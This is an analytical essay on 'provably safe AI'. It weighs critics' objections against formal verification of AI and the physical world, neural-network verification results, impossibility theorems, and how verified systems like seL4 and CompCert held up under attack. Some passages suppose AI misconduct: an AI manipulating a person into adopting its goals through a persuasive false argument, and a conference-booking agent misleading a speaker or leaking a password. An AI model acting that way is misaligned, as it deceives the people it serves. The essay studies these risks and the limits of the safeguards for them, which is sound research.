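A bound can also be correct but useless. Interval arithmetic, a simple way to calculate bounds, represents each number as a range of possible values. If x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0. But the simplest version of the method treats the two x's as unrelated, so it subtracts the largest possible value from the smallest and the smallest from the largest, and gives a range from −1 to 1.

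Splitting the range into ten equal pieces and calculating each separately narrows the answer to between −0.1 and 0.1. With 100 variables, though, splitting each range into ten would produce 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Omohundro hopes AI will find cleverer proofs that track how the variables are related. For a physical system, someone also has to establish that the ranges are right.

### Harmful DNA

Dickson's second challenge is that most AI threats people worry about are too complex to model. His main example is a DNA synthesis machine. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested proving that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound for a given machine and sequence. Dickson points out that a sequence could do harm in many ways. For example, it could encode a new virus, or somebody could insert it into human cells.

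Even for a virus, he thinks the only way to predict the effect precisely is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single "minimal cell", which is much simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating a body for a year would require about a billion billion times as much cell time, before counting the extra complexity of human cells or the interactions between them.

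Dickson's third challenge is that a simulation also needs a starting point. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They propose to infer these facts from data, with conservative allowances for uncertainty. Dickson thinks collecting the data could be the hardest part of the job.

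Dickson concludes that the data needed for strong guarantees won't be available for most AI threats in the near term. Efforts to map the human brain illustrate the difficulty. In 2024, scientists at Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. It contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain at the same resolution would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. The map still contained errors, and people had checked only a few hundred of the cells by hand. Viren Jain, one of the scientists, thought a map of an entire brain was unlikely within the next few decades.

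One commenter called this unfair. Simulating a human body would settle whether a sequence was harmful, but advocates had also proposed a much narrower goal, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Ammann's point that a rough but sound model doesn't need complete starting data also applies here.

Omohundro said he wanted proofs about DNA at "a much simpler and lower level". Anyone can buy a DNA synthesis machine for a few thousand dollars, with no controls on what it makes, even though the complete DNA sequence of smallpox is public. He would use a provable contract, with a secure chip that lets the machine make only sequences that a governing body has signed as safe.

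This answers Dickson's objection by proving only that the committee approved the sequence, and the committee could still be wrong. Similarly, a list of forbidden pathogens protects only against those someone thought to include. Either safeguard would be much better than no controls, and neither requires simulating a body. But the harder version comes from Tegmark and Omohundro themselves. In their response to the bioterrorism scenario, the AI that designs biochemicals needs a proof that its designs are safe for humans.

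When Martinez Suñe pointed out that the framework allows for some risk, Dickson replied that a guarantee of no more than a 1% chance of making a bioweapon would be of little interest, since human adversaries will be trying to misuse the machine. He also suspected that a model good enough to give 50% confidence would be nearly as hard to build as one that gave almost 100%. That second claim may be true of predicting what an unknown virus does to a body, but it is less plausible for a machine that checks signatures, because engineers can estimate how often the parts fail.

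Dickson thinks misinformation may be even harder to model than DNA. Whether a chatbot's answer misleads people depends on who reads it and where they repeat it, and even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context. The two sides partly agree here, because Ammann also excludes chatbots from the areas where she thinks guaranteed safe AI is promising.

### Would better AI solve the modelling problem?

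Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will do much of the work. Dickson accepts in his fourth challenge that AI will help to find proofs, but he sees much less evidence that it will help with models and specifications. Experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain scanning. Because he defines AGI as roughly equal to a human expert, he doubts that even a vast number of AGIs would transform these fields. If only superintelligence can provide major help, that help will come too late to make superintelligence safe.

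Omohundro called this "our biggest challenge". He pointed to progress in autoformalisation, in which AI translates textbooks, code and design documents into formal statements, and expected much of engineering to be formalised this way. In 2024 he cited experts who thought AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Rapid progress since then has changed the minds of people like Donaldson, who had given up on formal methods years earlier.

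Dickson's argument from expert hours is weak, because 10,000 AGIs working around the clock would put in a million hours in just over four days. The better reason for doubt is that more thinking can't replace a measurement nobody has made. To find out what an unfamiliar protein does in a human cell, someone may have to run an experiment, and faster thinking doesn't make cells grow faster. AI could therefore transform the formalisation of existing engineering knowledge much sooner than it fills the gaps in biology.

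### Whether the proof describes this machine

Dickson's fifth challenge is that, even with a perfect model, a buyer would still need to know that the DNA synthesiser on the bench matches the one in the proof. A manufacturer could have made a faulty part or hidden a back door in the circuits. To rule this out, inspectors might have to take the machine apart, and their access would create new security risks. This complicates the argument by Dalrymple and colleagues that proof certificates would help rivals cooperate because anyone could check one without having to trust the others much.

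The problem is worse with an online chatbot, because a customer can check a proof about an AI system but can't tell whether that system is the one answering. Dickson concludes that proofs about deployed machines will need intensive, continuous physical inspection, including access to hardware and source code. In 2024 he doubted that the leading AI companies would agree to this.

Omohundro's answer relies on secure hardware and trustworthy records. Sensors would detect tampering, and the hardware would keep a record of each component from manufacture through maintenance. A buyer could then check the machine's history as well as the proof.

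The scheme would reduce the problem considerably, because inspectors could concentrate on the factories that make the secure chips instead of examining every machine that contains one. They would still have to inspect those factories, though, and a false record at the start would make all the later checks worthless. Dickson is right that mathematics can't remove the need for inspection, but good hardware might make inspection much easier than he assumes.

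### Secure software can still do harm

Proving that a program is secure is much easier than proving that it harms nothing else. The commenter who compared DNA to an unknown bug in somebody else's database server was making this general point. He is an enthusiast for proof-carrying code, and he expected extensions of current techniques to make near-complete security proofs achievable.

A security proof has to show that a program does only what its specification allows, whatever input it receives. An attacker can send anything, but the proof concerns only one program, whose code engineers have. A proof of harmlessness has to show that no sequence of the program's actions would damage any other system it might affect. A program that affected nothing could avoid this problem, but it would be useless.

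Omohundro replied that critics were attacking "magical" uses of formal methods, while he mainly wanted to use proofs for mundane things, such as checking whether a computer performed a calculation correctly, what data developers used to train a model, and where a component came from. In a November 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark likewise concentrated on using neural networks to write verified code instead of deploying the networks directly.

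These are good uses of proofs, and Dickson would welcome many of them. He hopes verification will make cars and drones safer and help protect the software that runs power and water treatment plants. He and Omohundro disagree mainly about whether such projects can be extended to guarantee safety against the worst threats.

### Safety as a property of whole systems

Zac Hatfield-Dodds declined an invitation to co-author "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", although he supports the research as part of a diverse portfolio. He doesn't think any of its approaches would guarantee safety. In his view, safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology. He asks what a world model and a specification would look like for a biology laboratory, and how they could block dangerous experiments without blocking legitimate research by biologists like Kevin Esvelt.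 Both might use the same equipment and many of the same techniques.

He knows the tools and maintains one himself, Hypothesis, which tests software by generating random inputs and which he estimates about a million developers use. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Something can go wrong between any of these. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because its designers still have to convince everyone that it matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

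In the talk, he said a proof that DNA is safe for humans would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The figure is obviously rhetorical, but his reason is sound: biologists don't know what all the DNA in humans does. He also argued that people can't avoid the dangers of AI by using it only to write verified software, because machine learning will remain better at some jobs. And once a tool can identify the best action, somebody will connect it to a robot and run it in a loop.

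Omohundro used the 2024 collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore to try to show what proofs could do for a large physical system. A container ship lost power and drifted into one of the bridge's piers, killing six people. The ship's backup generator supplied the electrical systems but not the propulsion. He asked how many other ships had the same weakness, and how many bridges were as vulnerable.

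A commenter asked how anyone could prove that a ship wouldn't lose power. The calculation is impossible at the level of basic physics and trivial on a circuit diagram, which assumes that power sources never fail. Engineers would have to choose a level of detail in between and list the possible failures, with no guarantee that the list would include every failure that could actually happen.

The commenter also questioned whether design was the problem. A ship stays clear of bridges only if engineers design it well, managers don't remove essential safety features, shipbuilders follow the design, the crew follows the manuals, and nothing unforeseen happens. A proof about the design helps only with the first of these. The commenter added that all this has to go right for some 60,000 ships. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a bridge in a given year, the chance that at least one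 would do so would be about 6%.

Omohundro accepted that physical failures are inevitable. He wanted to limit how often they happen and how much damage they do, and he suggested an anchor that drops automatically when a ship loses power. He agreed that the human steps matter today, but expected robots to take over much of the physical work. Formal rules could then govern manufacture, operation and maintenance as well as design.

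The automatic anchor is a good idea, and it doesn't need a complete model of the ship. Replacing fallible workers with robots would be a much bigger step. It would bring more of the system under formal rules, but it would give attackers many more machines to take over, and someone would still have to decide what the rules should be.

### Security proofs that used the wrong definition

Wei Dai's doubts come from cryptography, which has tried for decades to prove systems secure. A typical proof shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is very hard. The guarantee depends on the definition of "break". If a cipher counts as broken only when an attacker can recover the whole message, then a cipher that reveals the first half of every message could still count as secure.

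Dai wrote that proofs in cryptography, or the definitions of security they rely on, often turn out to be wrong, and that such mistakes continued despite decades of work on definitions and proof techniques. He expected proving an AGI safe to be far harder, with much less time to find the errors. He acknowledged that his experience in cryptography was more than a decade old.

He also described how a definition could miss what people care about. In his example, an AI gives someone living in an impregnable fortress an extremely convincing but mistaken philosophical argument, and the person adopts the AI's goals. Their property is still secure in the ordinary sense, but they now use it as the AI wants. To rule this out, a specification would have to distinguish between persuading people and subverting them, and Dai doesn't see how to do this without first saying what people's goals are.

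Omohundro acknowledges that cryptographic proofs rest on unproven assumptions. Many assume that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. If there are none, many systems with security proofs may be insecure. He would keep such assumptions to a minimum and build on a few standard ones that researchers can test in many contexts. Some forms of cryptography need no such assumptions but are less convenient.

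This is a sensible way to handle doubtful assumptions, but it doesn't help with a bad definition. A theorem about one-way functions would not help the owner of the fortress discover that somebody had manipulated him. Cryptographers have improved their definitions by publishing them and letting others look for attacks, which takes time. Dai's argument therefore applies most strongly to new and ambitious specifications, and much less to a rule that a server must reject commands without a valid signature.

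### The bet on an unpickable lock

Hatfield-Dodds treated one of the 14 projects in Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* as a test of the whole approach. The project was to design a mechanical lock and prove that nobody could pick it. AI would help simulate both the locks and the ways of picking them. Existing locks leave plenty of room for improvement, since an unskilled intruder can open many front doors by tapping a filed-down "bump key" with a mallet.

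Omohundro suggested separating the part of the lock that senses the shape of the key from the part that checks whether the shape is correct. In ordinary locks, sensing and checking happen in the same place, and lock-pickers exploit this. If the two parts were isolated, an attacker at the keyhole would learn nothing about the correct key.

Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would attempt the project, that it would fail in design or manufacture, or that somebody would pick the lock. He called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He offered to stake up to $10,000 at odds of up to 10 to 1, so someone betting against him could risk $1,000 to win $10,000. Omohundro declined the bet, but Goldhaber accepted.

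They settled on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the proof doesn't establish that nobody can mechanically pick it, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three consistent copies.
- If the lock exists, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed, for example in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds.
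- If it is unclear whether anyone really produced the lock, or if no credible expert tries to pick it, each gives half his stake to a charity they agree on.

Hatfield-Dodds also wanted the design to allow at least a thousand different secure keys, and he wanted attackers to see it in advance, so that the lock couldn't rely on secrecy. The two agreed to let the team that runs LessWrong settle disputes.

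The first difficulty was specifying what counted as picking the lock. One commenter asked whether a custom-built device that opened it in some surprising way would qualify. Presumably a robot arm that took the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket would not. Another replied that they shouldn't try to settle this before betting, because any definition would have loopholes and finding a good one was a large part of what the project had to achieve. This commenter preferred to let the arbiter judge whichever definition the proof used.

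Goldhaber later put his chances of winning below 10%, because no relevant hardware project had started within six months. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work. At odds of 10 to 1, he would break even with about a 9% chance.

The bet is still open in October 2026, and its first deadline is less than three months away. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody has built the lock, he will have been right about how much interest the project would attract. But that result would not show whether anyone could prove a lock unpickable, because experts would have had no lock to test.

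## Whether trained neural networks can be verified

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that provably safe AIs will mostly not be neural networks, because trained networks look too messy to verify. Other researchers are trying to verify them anyway. In the workshop paper *Position*, Singh and Chawla argue that formal methods can prove that a trained model has the safety properties people want, and can guide its training towards them. If they are right, developers could keep using the kind of AI they already know how to build.

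Researchers have so far proved useful properties of small neural networks and much narrower properties of some larger ones. They are still far from being able to verify large language models.

### How to bound a network's output

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

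In a method called bound propagation, a verifier starts with a set of inputs, such as all the images that differ from a photograph of a stop sign by at most one level of brightness per pixel. It then works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range that must contain each neuron's output. If the final ranges guarantee that "stop sign" gets the highest score, the network labels every image in the set correctly.

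Suppose a network has one input, x, and two neurons that each compute ReLU(x). The output is the first neuron minus the second, so it is always 0. When x is between 0 and 1, both neurons pass it on unchanged and the network computes f(x) = x − x. Simple interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as unrelated, so it returns an output range of −1 to 1.

Better verifiers keep a formula for each neuron. Here both formulas are x, so subtracting them gives exactly 0. This gets harder if x can range from −1 to 1, because ReLU bends at 0 and no single straight line describes it. The verifier can instead bound ReLU(x) between two lines, x/2 and x/2 + ½. The bound on the output is then −½ to ½, which is better but still too loose.

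The verifier now splits the inputs at 0. Both neurons output 0 when x is negative and x when x is positive, so the network outputs 0 in each half and the proof is complete. A method called branch and bound repeats this splitting wherever a bound is too loose to settle the question. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could in theory require 2³⁰⁰ cases, though verifiers can usually settle large groups of them together.

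Errors tend to grow with depth because the analysis of each layer treats the previous layer's excess range as possible. Suppose a layer receives a and b, both between −1 and 1, and outputs a + b and a − b. A second layer does the same to those outputs and gets 2a and 2b, which lie between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 because it ignores that both outputs of the first layer depend on the same two numbers. With more such layers, the computed range becomes twice as loose every two layers, so after 20 layers it is 1,024 times too wide. Using formulas removes the error in this example, but in a real network every ReLU that bends within its range leaves a gap between its two lines, and later layers can magnify the gaps.

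### What the best verifiers can do

An annual competition compares verifiers on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scored points by proving the property or finding a counterexample, and lost 15 times as many points for a wrong answer.

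The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or about 94%. Of its answers, 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples, so the 94% measures how often the verifier reached an answer, not how often the networks passed. The same tool placed first of seven the previous year, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

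Splitting seems to matter a great deal for proofs. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples and then calculates bounds without splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs.

The networks vary enormously in size:

| Network's task | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a simulated drone | 275 | The drone settles into stable flight |
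| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | Variants of a sentence get the same label |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice is suitable in specified situations |
| Classifying images with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel by one brightness level does not change the label |
| Classifying images with an older design, VGG-16 | 138 million | Changing some or all of the pixels slightly does not change the label |

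A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. There were only 18 problems for VGG-16, and some of them allow only one pixel of the image to change. Vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, are much harder to verify for their size. The ones supplied for verification have only two or three layers and a substitute for one standard component. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

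Nearly a third of the problems come from the sentence classifiers, one of which recognises when somebody is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first converts each sentence into numbers. Researchers generate variants of a sentence, find the smallest box containing all their numbers, and ask for a proof that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box.

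Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may become less accurate. One image classifier in the competition correctly labeled 84% of test images. For 66%, a verifier could also prove that no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel would alter that label. When the researchers trained the same design to withstand changes of up to eight levels, the figures fell to 57% and 35%.

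Users also have to trust the verifier, which is ordinary software and may have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be especially useful now that AI can write verifiers. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It came second, with 3,108 problems settled and no recorded errors.

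### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

General-purpose verifiers don't use any explanation of how a network does its job. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such an explanation could shorten proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. They studied single-layer transformers on a toy task called Max-of-K, in which the network receives K numbers and has to name the largest.

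Suppose a network's input is K = 4 numbers, each with 64 possible values. A computer can check the network's output on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, which proves the network's exact accuracy. This would be infeasible for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, because there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just 10 fragments.

An explanation of how the network works can avoid much of this work. If the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it, a proof can compare the network's attention within each of only 4,096 pairs of numbers and check the copying separately. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. But they couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof that covers copying.

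Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle. A trained network carries out its algorithm only approximately, and the small deviations have no pattern that a proof can exploit. The proof has to assume the worst case for all of them at once, so even a good explanation of the network may give a weak bound. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for heuristic guarantees about typical cases. This could make the method work on larger networks, but it would offer less protection against an attacker who looks for unusual cases.

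A bound on average accuracy has a similar weakness, because a network that is right on 99% of 17 million inputs is still wrong on about 170,000, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, but it presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations of networks. Evaluating explanations may be the best use of compact proofs for now, because a poor explanation will give a poor bound even if it sounds convincing.

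### Are useful bounds possible for language models?

Omohundro and his critics argued in 2024 about whether trained neural networks can be verified. One of the 14 projects he had proposed with Goldhaber was a library of machine-learning methods with provable bounds. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would prove any non-trivial bounds, partly because GPUs don't always give the same result when they repeat a computation.

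The reason is rounding. The common 32-bit number format can't represent 100,000,001, so a computer using it rounds that number to 100,000,000. It therefore calculates (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 as 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 as 1. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next.

Omohundro didn't see this as a serious obstacle, since a proof only needs ranges wide enough to include every possible result. Another commenter replied that for a model such as Llama 3 405B, running with 8-bit numbers, the ranges would become too wide to rule anything out. Engineers would at least have to assume that rounding errors were random. The commenter thought this assumption was reasonable and necessary, because someone who controlled the order of every addition could probably make the model behave dangerously, in which case it couldn't be proven safe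 without the assumption.

Omohundro again hoped that cleverer proofs that track how numbers are related would help. The commenter agreed that they would, but said that tracking every relationship would take exponential time.

The competition results support Omohundro on the general point, because good verifiers get useful bounds where simple intervals fail. But they support the commenter on today's language models, since Llama 3 405B has about five million times as many parameters as the larger of the competition's vision transformers. Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, on steps towards verifying large GPT models, so researchers are at least working on the problem.

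Even for small networks, rounding can make a counterexample valid with one version of the software and invalid with another if it lies very close to the boundary between two answers. The organisers therefore chose one version to judge all counterexamples.

Even with tighter bounds, it would be unclear what to prove. A language model outputs scores for possible next words. A verifier could show that these scores stay within certain limits, but nobody knows how to specify which scores would lead to a harmful conversation.

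### Checking the output instead of the network

Omohundro conceded that trying to bound transformers might not be fruitful. His programme can leave the network unverified because it requires proofs only about the programs and plans the network produces. This avoids most of the difficulties above but loses some of what a verified network could provide.

One advantage of verifying a collision-avoidance network is that engineers know before take-off that its advice will be acceptable in every situation the specification covers. If they only check each piece of advice as it arrives, they may not discover that it is unacceptable until seconds before a collision. A fallback controller can take over, but the aircraft is then only as safe as the fallback.

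Checking an output also requires a way to recognise a good one without relying on the network. A program that comes with a proof can be checked this way. But if a car's vision network reports that the road is clear, there is no formal definition of a pedestrian to check the report against. Verifying the network would help only a little. It would typically show that tiny changes to the image would not change the report, but the report could still be wrong.

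A checker can verify only part of what makes a chatbot's answer safe. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child. A checker can confirm that the dose matches the child's stated weight and stays below the daily limit. It can't confirm that the parent gave the right weight, that the child doesn't have meningitis, or that a reassuring answer won't stop the parent from calling a doctor. The developer could restrict the chatbot to giving the checked dose, but it would then do no more than a dose calculator.

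An open-ended agent can do more damage because it acts. If a company asks one to organise a conference, verified software can stop it from spending more than £20,000, deleting files or emailing anyone who isn't on a list. These limits are valuable and hold whatever the network outputs. The agent could still book a venue without wheelchair access, mislead a speaker about the fee, or send a password to somebody on the list. Tighter limits would prevent some of this, but companies want agents largely because they can't specify every step themselves.

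Output checking therefore works best where answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with code and mathematics.

### What two impossibility papers prove

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. This sounds fatal to provably safe AI, but it depends on their definitions:

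- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof uses the same kind of self-referring program as the proof of Rice's theorem. This program runs forever if the system answers that the program always stops, and stops otherwise. A safe system can't give that answer, because it would be false, so the program always stops. Anyone who trusts the system can follow this short argument, but the system can never give the correct answer itself, so it isn't an AGI.

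Panigrahy and Sharan obtain similar results for planning and for finding routes through finite networks of points. They also consider a weaker kind of safety, in which the system's probabilities must be within 25 percentage points of the truth. If such a system always finishes its calculations, there is still a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time but for which the system always declines to give an answer.

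These results have little effect on systems designed for verifiability. "Safe" here means truthful, so a system that truthfully announced a plan to flood a town would count as safe. A sound proof checker is safe in this sense, and a gatekeeper is supposed to refuse when it lacks a proof. The gatekeeper doesn't have to be an AGI, and the AI behind it doesn't have to be safe or trusted.

The theorem does apply to the AI and the checker together if people trust their combined output. It implies that the pair will fail to certify something a human could prove. But the example is a program designed to query the system evaluating it, and engineers can usually avoid writing such programs. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that such programs may become less far-fetched as AI becomes more general.

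In a June 2026 preprint, Gumbau Mezquita argues that no certificate can be guaranteed to survive unrestricted self-modification. He also argues that, even for fixed systems, no verifier can at once be infallible, certify every safe system and run fast enough to be practical. Limiting the verifier to finite machines doesn't help, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds for all finite hardware configurations. He accepts that certifying one particular design, which is what engineers usually want, is possible in principle, though it may take far too long.

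His theorem about self-modification assumes that the modification process would turn at least one safe system into an unsafe one, so it doesn't apply if a fixed checker rejects every change that lacks a sound proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita concedes the same for systems that allow only a small, fixed set of changes.

He also claims that any verifier that accepts good evidence can be fooled, because it can examine only finitely many inputs and a system could behave well on exactly those. This is a fair criticism of testing, but his definition covers only verifiers that judge a system by its behaviour on a finite list of inputs. Bound propagation uses the network's weights, so it can prove that x − x is 0 for every number between 0 and 1 without trying any of them.

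His last major argument is against using one AGI to supervise another. He thinks an adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervised, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on forever. This is a serious worry for anyone who plans to have AIs judge other AIs, but it doesn't apply to a proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code that never change.

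## How verified systems have held up in use and under attack

A proof checker can be tiny, but the systems people want to protect are much larger. A helicopter with verified software, for example, still has a camera, a radio and plenty of ordinary code. For more than a decade, hackers, automated testing tools and, more recently, AI models have tried to break verified software. They have had little success against the proved code, but they have found many flaws in the things that proofs depend on, including, in 2026, a widely used proof checker.

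### The seL4 kernel and the helicopter

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel cut down to the few functions that need full control of the machine. Its main job is to keep other programs apart, so that an attacker who takes over one can't reach the rest. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, its developers finished proving in July 2009 that the C code does what its specification requires. Later proofs established that the kernel stops programs from changing data or learning information without permission. In 2026, the company Proofcraft completed the proof about learning information for 64-bit Arm processors.

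If their assumptions hold, these proofs also rule out whole classes of common mistakes. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists buffer overflows as one such class. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, a mistake attackers have relied on for decades.

The best-known test of seL4 came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA started in 2012. Researchers first used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code in a hobbyist quadcopter (DARPA, 2025). Boeing then applied the same tools to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, and used seL4 to control which of its components could communicate.

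At the start of the programme, a red team of professional hackers could easily take over the aircraft. The Lifeboat Foundation's *DARPA perfects hacker-proof computer code* reports that after the rewrite, the team had six weeks with the helicopter and more access to its network than a real attacker could expect, but still failed to break the helicopter's defences.

DARPA later repeated the experiment in flight with two test pilots on board. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) describes attacks from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems but didn't affect the safe operation of the aircraft. The pilots couldn't tell the verified version from the old one when flying.

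The quadcopter also held out against hackers at Defcon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that a red team broke into a quadcopter with conventional software through its video camera, overwrote the encryption keys for its radio link, and flew it back to the team's base.

Darren Cofer, who worked on the project, told reporters that the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker", according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). In *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, Fisher claims only that systems built this way can be significantly more secure than current norms.

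Fisher's version fits the evidence better. About a fifth of the quadcopter's code was not rewritten, and the helicopter stayed safe even though attackers got into parts of it. The HACMS engineers separated the components, used safer programming languages and proved properties of the result, so the tests can't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. Separating the camera from the radio keys would have helped even without a proof, though the engineers would have had less reason to trust the separation.

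### A compiler and a cryptography library

Random testing of compilers provides a fairer comparison because it runs the same tests on verified and unverified compilers. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program should. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. If two compilers translate the same program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler is wrong.

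Researchers using Csmith, a tool for testing compilers, reported more than 325 bugs over three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) attributes 11 of the bugs to CompCert, but the verified part of CompCert had none of the optimisation errors found in all the other compilers. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers' original paper as saying that, by early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time.

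Csmith later found programs that made newer versions of CompCert stop with an internal error, as a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* describes. The proof allows this because it only guarantees that any code the compiler produces is correct. CompCert's record is strong evidence that proofs prevent accidental errors, but weaker evidence about how well they hold up against attackers, because Csmith generates programs at random rather than targeting weak points.

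Verified cryptography has had much wider use. In 2016, Microsoft Research, the French institute Inria, Carnegie Mellon University and others began Project Everest to build verified software for secure web connections. Researchers proved that the code in its cryptographic library, HACL\*, computes the right function, uses memory safely, and avoids some common ways of leaking secrets through timing. Mozilla put code from the library into the Firefox browser in 2017, and the Linux kernel and the Python language later adopted parts of it. Years of use in such prominent targets are some evidence that the code is secure, but they are not a controlled test like the one DARPA ran on the helicopter.

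A dispute in 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell which parts of a "verified" library have been verified. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* explains that the company's libcrux library contains HACL\* code translated into Rust and unverified hand-written additions. Cryspen verified many core modules of its newer algorithms, but not all its code. It wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

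Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) disputes this claim by Cryspen, which it calls CE Labs. In *Verification Theatre*, Symbolic Software's founder, Kobeissi (2026), lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. One caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal because two versions of the code used different byte orders for a number. Symbolic Software and Cryspen are in a bitter dispute, so neither is a neutral source. But Kobeissi places nine of the thirteen vulnerabilities, including the one that affected Signal, in unverified code, and those nine are compatible with Cryspen's claim.

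### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

To find out where such flaws occur, Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on the data even when machines crash. Such protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly.

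"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found 16 bugs in three verified systems. Two were in specifications, three in the tools that ran the proofs, and 11 in the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The study found none in the protocols, whereas the public bug reports for four mature unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs from a single year.

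Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems had far more features and users. The contrast in protocol bugs is still impressive, as is the concentration of bugs at these edges, where the code typically came to only a few hundred lines.

### Specifications that left something out

If a network delivers the same message twice, a request to add 1 to a counter should still add only 1. IronFleet's code handled this correctly, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and had never meant the specification to cover duplicate messages. That is a reasonable answer from the developers, but someone who read only that the server was "verified" could easily have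 been misled.

A check in Chapar was supposed to confirm that anybody who could see a post announcing a photo could also see the photo. It mistakenly tested for the post instead of the photo, at a point where the program had already established that the post was there, so the check could never fail.

The most widespread example involved Wi-Fi. WPA2, the standard that protected most wireless networks, begins each connection with a handshake between the device and the access point. In 2005, researchers published a hand-written proof that the handshake keeps the encryption key secret and confirms each side's identity to the other. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key, which could let the attacker decrypt traffic.

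The attack did not contradict the proof, because the attacker never learned the key or impersonated anyone in the handshake. The proof covered the messages the two sides exchanged, but not when a device starts using the key. Wei Dai's warning about definitions of security applies here, even though the handshake was simple and experts had studied it for more than a decade.

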